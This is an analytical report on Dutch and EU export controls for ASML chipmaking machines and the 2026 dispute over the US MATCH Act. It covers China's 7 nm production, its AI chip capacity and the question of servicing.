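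The trade minister, Reinette Klever, gave security as the reason, saying that technological developments had increased the risks of exporting these machines, according to Reuters' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. By then, Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC had made advanced chips by exposing wafers many times on such machines. Klever later told parliament, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen* (2024), that the government had come to see the older machines as relevant to advanced chips with military uses.

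The timing suggests that the rule was also meant to bring licensing decisions under Dutch control. The US Department of Commerce had updated its own rules the day before, and the Dutch rule used the American wording on lithography. Both models already needed a US licence for advanced Chinese plants, so the main change for those sales was that the Dutch government decided instead of the US. Dutch MPs had questioned what the US requirement meant for the country's sovereignty, and ASML was struggling with two sets of licensing requirements. ASML called the new rule "a technical change" that would harmonise licensing, and expected no financial effect.

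That change could still let the Dutch government approve a sale that the United States would have blocked, because the US exception requires the exporting country to control the machine but not to refuse a licence. The United States could also take the power back by amending its own regulation.

BIS has since edited the paragraph. The earlier text made an exception if the exporting country "has a commodity specified" on a control list, which could be read to mean any commodity. The version in force in August 2026, in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, says "this commodity". Other paragraphs now set a zero threshold for a wide range of chipmaking equipment that is going to China and contains at least one US-made chip, though they also allow exclusions.

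In parliament, the liberal party VVD asked whether the government wanted to restrict ASML's exports to China. Klever answered no, saying in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America* (2024) that the measure served to control exports, not to limit them, and applied to all countries alike. This describes the law accurately, because a licence requirement is not a ban. But her answer gives little indication of the effect on China, since the government does not disclose how many licences it refuses.

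Laurens Dassen, the MP who had questioned Schreinemacher about US motives in 2022, raised a different objection. He argued that Chinese companies could make advanced chips on older ASML machines only by combining them with very advanced American etching equipment, which removes material from the wafer to form the pattern. US companies could still sell that equipment to China after Washington had pressed the Dutch to stop the EUV sale. The United States did not restrict it until October 2022, and Dassen said it did so only because Dutch companies had insisted on equal treatment. Klever did not dispute this, but replied that she could not discuss talks with foreign partners, that a level playing field was important and that each country made its own decisions.

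China's commerce ministry expressed "dissatisfaction" with the new Dutch rule and accused the United States of coercing other countries into tighter controls "to maintain its global hegemony", according to *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules* (van Gerven, 2024). Two days before the announcement, the Financieele Dagblad had reported that Beijing was threatening to shut ASML out of the Chinese market. Asked about the possible consequences, the Dutch government said it would not speculate about other countries' measures (Tweede Kamer, 2024).

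### Measuring tools, upgrades and software

With the older immersion machines on the list, Klever turned to equipment that helps a chipmaker get more out of a machine it already has. She published the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) on 15 January 2025, and it took effect on 1 April. Its main additions related to lithography were:

- inspection systems that can find defects of 21 nm or smaller on patterned wafers, if they use one of four specified technologies, such as several electron beams at once;
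- systems that measure overlay on finished patterns to within 0.5 nm, if they are built to work inside the equipment that coats and develops wafers or can switch wavelength within 25 milliseconds;
- equipment that raises the output of a listed immersion machine by 1% or more;
- software that uses computer models to optimise the patterns on masks for DUV machines.

The measuring systems matter because a chipmaker can correct some alignment errors after an exposure. As ChinaTalk explains, a lithography machine first prints its pattern in a temporary layer. The chipmaker measures the overlay error and, if it is too large, strips the layer off and exposes the wafer again with corrections. Repeating the exposure improves accuracy but takes machine time, so a plant that relies on it needs more lithography machines to make the same number of chips. Better measuring tools could therefore help a Chinese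 plant make up for a less precise machine, but with lower output per machine.

The 1% limit on upgrades is so strict that adding three wafers an hour to a machine that processes 250 requires a licence. Without such a limit, a customer could have expanded its capacity through upgrades alone, avoiding the licence needed to buy another machine.

The regulation also added several deposition and cleaning tools. Klever justified the changes by "the latest technological insights" and said they affected only a small part of the exporters' product range. Unlike the two earlier regulations, this one came without an estimate of the number of applications.

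### Part of the list becomes EU law

The European Commission eventually bypassed the deadlock in the Wassenaar Arrangement by adopting Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003 on 8 September 2025. The regulation replaced all of Annex I. The Commission published the new list in its *EU list of dual use items* (2025) on 14 November, and it took effect the next day.

Until then, Annex I had followed what the export control regimes agreed. The new version also included goods that the EU member states had endorsed but the regimes could not unanimously agree on, according to the University of Liège (2025). The Commission gave these goods their own "500" series of codes, the law firm Hogan Lovells noted.

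The legal basis for this update is less obvious than for earlier ones. Article 17(1) of the Regulation allows the Commission to amend Annex I in line with commitments that member states have accepted as members of the regimes. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, the Commission relied on commitments by EU countries, as members of Wassenaar, to control goods not yet on the Wassenaar list. This is a broad reading of Article 17(1), because it treats a promise by some members of a regime much like a decision by the regime itself.

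The Dutch government amended its list in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). Immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less moved to Annex I, along with EUV pellicles and some deposition tools. Machines between 1.50 and 2.40 nm stayed on the Dutch list, as did the upgrades, the measuring tools and the mask software. Customs replaced the affected licences with EU ones for the same remaining period and value, so exporters did not have to reapply.

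| ASML machines | Resolution by the legal formula | Overlay (DCO) | Dutch licence needed since | List since 15 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | Not relevant: wavelength below 193 nm | Any | 2018 or earlier | Annex I |
| NXT:2000i and later immersion models | 35.7 nm | 1.50 nm or less | 1 September 2023 | Annex I |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | 35.7 nm | Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | 7 September 2024 | Dutch list |
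| Dry DUV | 51.9 nm or more | Any | Not needed | None |

The government did not explain why the two older models stayed under a Dutch rule when other controls moved to EU law. One possible reason is that too few other countries had committed to controlling these models, since the Dutch rule followed an American one.

The split affects sales of used machines. A chipmaker in another EU country now needs a licence from its own government to sell a used NXT:2000i to China. It needs one for a used NXT:1980i only if that government has adopted a similar control or decided to apply the Dutch one.

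The move could also make Dutch licensing more open. The ministry must disclose licences for goods on the EU list, so its monthly overviews should now include new licences for the NXT:2000i and later models. It can still keep those for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i secret.

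## 2023 to December 2026: what China could still make, and the dispute over servicing

Three days before the Dutch list took effect on 1 September 2023, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose main processor SMIC had made in China. The Canadian firm TechInsights took the phone apart and concluded that SMIC had used a 7 nm process. SMIC had no EUV machine and had used immersion DUV machines, which ASML could sell without a Dutch licence until that week.

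Chinese chipmakers still own those machines and rely on ASML to keep them running. In April 2026 members of the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act, a bill to stop companies in allied countries from selling or servicing such equipment in China. The Dutch government opposed it, but by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill.

### How SMIC made 7 nm chips

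"7 nm" names a generation of chips and does not describe any particular dimension. The finest pattern an immersion machine can print in one exposure has 38 nm lines separated by 38 nm gaps, so it repeats every 76 nm. The patterns in the densest layers of a 7 nm chip repeat about every 40 nm or less.

A chipmaker can place lines closer together by splitting a layer between two masks. It prints and etches every second line, then prints the others in between, which reduces the distance between lines to 38 nm. Another method is to print one set of lines, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the original lines, which leaves two thin walls in place of each. Repeating the process leaves four walls for each original line. TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, made its first 7 nm chips in 2018 without EUV, so SMIC was using a known approach.

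Every extra pass takes machine time and adds etching, cleaning and measuring, any of which can go wrong. If each additional pass ruined 1% of the chips on a wafer, thirty additional passes would leave 0.99^30, or about 74%, of the chips that would otherwise have worked. AI processors are several times larger than phone chips, so each one is more likely to contain a defect. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that nearly 40% of Huawei's latest AI chips worked, up from about 20% a year earlier.

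### How many AI chips China can make

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading AI chip in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, 50% more than Kessler's upper estimate.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, compared total computing power instead of numbers of chips. In December 2025 he estimated that Huawei would produce about 5% as much as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage falls because Nvidia's output is forecast to grow faster than Huawei's.

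Some of Huawei's chips came from plants outside China. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another US think tank, wrote in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million AI chip dies that ended up with Huawei. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and some of Huawei's chips contain two. Huawei's sales figures can therefore overstate how many chips SMIC can make.

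These figures matter to the argument about AI policy in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024). Advanced AI needs very large numbers of specialised chips. Unlike data or algorithms, chips are physical objects that governments can count and withhold, and their supply chain is highly concentrated. Restricting chipmaking machines limits a country's capacity to make chips, so the effect lasts longer than that of blocking individual shipments. In 2021, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict both EUV and immersion DUV machines.

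The argument is stronger for EUV, which China has never been able to buy, than for immersion DUV. An immersion machine that exposes 250 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time would make about 1.75 million exposures a year. If each finished wafer needs 60 exposures, that is enough for about 29,000 wafers. With 60 large dies on each wafer and a yield of 40%, one machine could support about 700,000 working AI dies a year.

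The assumptions are rough, and a plant also needs many other tools and enough memory chips to go with the processors. But they show why a single licence can matter. A ban on new sales would limit output only slowly, because Chinese chipmakers already have many immersion machines and can move some of them from simpler chips to AI chips.

### Chinese substitutes

Critics argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy domestic tools they would otherwise reject. ASML has made this case against the MATCH Act, warning that a forced blockade would speed up the development of China's own equipment industry, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese news report.

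The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

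It is harder to show that the controls caused this. China was trying to build its own lithography machines long before 2018, and it would have had strategic reasons to continue even if ASML had been free to sell it everything. The controls probably did more to influence chipmakers such as SMIC. A company that can buy a proven ASML machine has little reason to spend months debugging a local one, but it has to consider this if it may lose access to ASML's machines.

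### Two tests of enforcement

In December 2025 Nieuwsuur reported that ASML parts and a machine had gone to Chinese institutes with links to the defence industry. ASML said it complied with export rules. The EU's embargo on China is only political, so such sales can be legal without a licence if the goods are not on a control list, and the CDIU may never see them. The report therefore raised more doubts about which goods the lists cover than about how Customs handles applications.

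A more serious allegation followed in June 2026, when it emerged that the US suspected an EUV machine was in China. Gore-Langton reported that ASML denied this. A complete machine would be hard to hide because it weighs about 180 tonnes and travels in some 40 containers. It would also be hard to run for long without ASML's parts and engineers.

Individual components are easier to move than whole machines. According to Reuters, the Shenzhen team had taken parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand. An export licence for a new machine gives the Dutch government little control over what happens to the machine's parts ten or fifteen years later.

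### Why servicing matters

A lithography machine has to align patterns to within a few nanometres, thousands of times a day. Its lasers wear out, its optics degrade and its moving stages drift out of position. Without replacement parts and regular calibration, it produces more faulty chips and eventually stops working. Chinese engineers can do some of the maintenance themselves and take parts from other machines, but they would find it much harder to replace ASML's software and specialised components.

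A ban on servicing could therefore reduce China's output in a way that a ban on sales cannot, because it affects machines already in China. It would also make enforcement harder by keeping ASML's engineers, who see where the machines are and what condition they are in, out of the plants.

Some servicing already needs permission because the Dutch and EU lists together cover specially designed parts, software and upgrades. US rules also restrict what US citizens and residents can do for advanced Chinese plants. But the Dutch and EU rules apply mainly to goods and know-how that leave the EU, so they do not necessarily cover an engineer in China who recalibrates a machine with what is already on site.

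The MATCH Act defines servicing much more broadly, to include installation, calibration, repair, training, software updates and troubleshooting, whether on site or remote.

### How the MATCH Act would work

Representative Baumgartner of Washington State introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) on 2 April with co-sponsors from both parties. It sets out the following procedure:

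1. US officials immediately begin asking allied supplier countries to adopt matching controls.
2. Within 60 days they list the equipment and Chinese plants that the controls should cover.
3. Within 150 days they either certify that every allied supplier has complied or give Congress a list of those that have not.
4. They then extend US controls to equipment from the countries on that list.

For the last step, the bill relies on the Foreign Direct Product Rule, a zero threshold for controlled US content, and a test based on chips. The chip test covers any foreign machine containing a chip whose design or production presumably involved US technology. It is hard to see how any modern ASML machine could fall outside all three tests.

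Officials could also restrict the use of US components that foreign machines need. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which Baumgartner offered later in April, lists DUV light sources as a possible chokepoint. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes them in San Diego, so the United States could restrict their use without claiming authority over the whole machine.

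The original bill would block sales and servicing of the listed equipment throughout China, including all immersion DUV machines regardless of overlay. Existing plants owned by foreign companies would be exempt. The bill would also stop almost any foreign equipment from reaching certain plants, including those of SMIC, Huawei and Chinese toolmakers.

ASML now needs a Dutch licence to sell an NXT:1980i to a Chinese-owned plant that makes chips for cars, and the minister can grant it. Under the original bill, the Netherlands would have to refuse the licence, or the United States would block the sale. ASML currently needs no Dutch licence to sell SMIC a dry DUV machine, but the bill would bar that sale too.

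The US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which Senator Ricketts introduced on 13 April, emphasizes diplomacy more and calls for "positive incentives" to persuade allies. Before overriding an ally, officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomatic channels and that further delay would harm US national security.

| | House bill, 2 April | House substitute, April | Senate bill, 13 April |
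|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Lithography machines | All immersion DUV, regardless of overlay | Defined through entries on the US control list | All immersion DUV |
| Export licences | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Policy of denial |
| Servicing | Licence required, policy of denial | Licence required, no stated policy of denial | Licence required, policy of denial |
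| Expiry | After five years | After five years | None |

A presumption of denial means officials normally refuse but can make exceptions. The Senate bill also defines when a Chinese product counts as a substitute. Chinese production must be able to meet 75% of demand from the restricted countries, and advanced chipmakers elsewhere must be at least as willing to use the Chinese tool as the market leader's. Immersion DUV stays on the list whatever the result of this test.

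The version that negotiators prepared for the defence bill gives allies 150 days and softens the rule on servicing, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned outright from doing so. How much this matters depends on how readily the US would grant permission.

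### Could the Netherlands comply?

The Dutch government could meet a 150-day deadline. The first Dutch list took effect 177 days after the government announced it in March 2023, but the September 2024 extension took effect within a day. For machines already on a list, the minister could refuse every application without changing the law. Licensing policies with the same practical effect as the US controls would be enough under the House texts and the Senate bill.

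Refusing every application would be hard to reconcile with the Dutch policy of judging each case separately and applying the same rules to all countries. Before it could refuse licences for dry DUV machines, the government would also have to add them to the Dutch list and, under EU law, justify doing so on grounds of public security or human rights. That would be difficult if a Chinese plant wanted the machines to make simple chips.

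The US would also continue to supervise an ally that complied. All three texts let US officials lift the US controls once an ally has matched them, but require officials to restore them if the ally later weakens its own. The House substitute explicitly includes a country's licensing practices in this assessment. The CDIU would still issue licences in the minister's name, but a pattern of approvals could lead the US to restore its controls.

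### The dispute of 2026

The sponsors mainly argue that China is exploiting differences between US and allied controls. If a US company cannot sell a tool but a Dutch or Japanese company can sell something similar, the US company loses business and the control does little to slow China. The sponsors also want to stop Chinese toolmakers from using allied components to build competing machines. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said "don't send equipment to make those chips to China", according to Faisal.

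This argument is strongest where rival companies sell interchangeable tools. No US company makes immersion DUV machines, so banning them would not win back lithography sales for American firms. The case for banning them is based on security, since Chinese companies have already used them to make 7 nm chips.

Dutch ministers began lobbying against the MATCH Act well before it reached the defence bill. In June, Sjoerdsma was visibly irritated after talks in Washington (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). Members of the Dutch cabinet had also visited shortly before. In July, lawmakers moved to add the Act and two other chip measures to the defence bill, and Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

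The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). It told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). In a parliamentary debate on 26 November, Sjoerdsma said the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far". He warned that ASML might be unable to do any business in China, Quell reported.

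IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion, which is the most pessimistic outcome. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, down from 33% in 2025. The actual loss could be well below the maximum because the MATCH Act exempts existing foreign-owned plants and the softer servicing rule would allow some work to continue, though Chinese retaliation could increase the loss.

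The Dutch government also has a domestic interest in protecting ASML. In 2024, amid concern that the company would expand abroad, the government announced Project Beethoven, a €2.5 billion programme for housing, transport and education, mainly in the region around ASML's headquarters. US control over much of ASML's sales would weaken its efforts to keep the company's growth in the Netherlands.

Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the proposed MATCH Act "disproportionate and unacceptable" on 27 November and said he would raise it with President Donald Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, 2026). A few days later, alongside President Emmanuel Macron in Paris, he called it "extremely unwise". The Dutch parliament also wrote to Congress, arguing that the restrictions could undermine the technological lead they were supposed to protect (The Hague Insider,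 *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

These appeals had not stopped the bill by early December. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval negotiators needed to attach them to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Jetten then announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026)). As of 7 December the measure was still not law, and Sjoerdsma was due to travel to Washington that week for a last attempt to stop it (The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026)).
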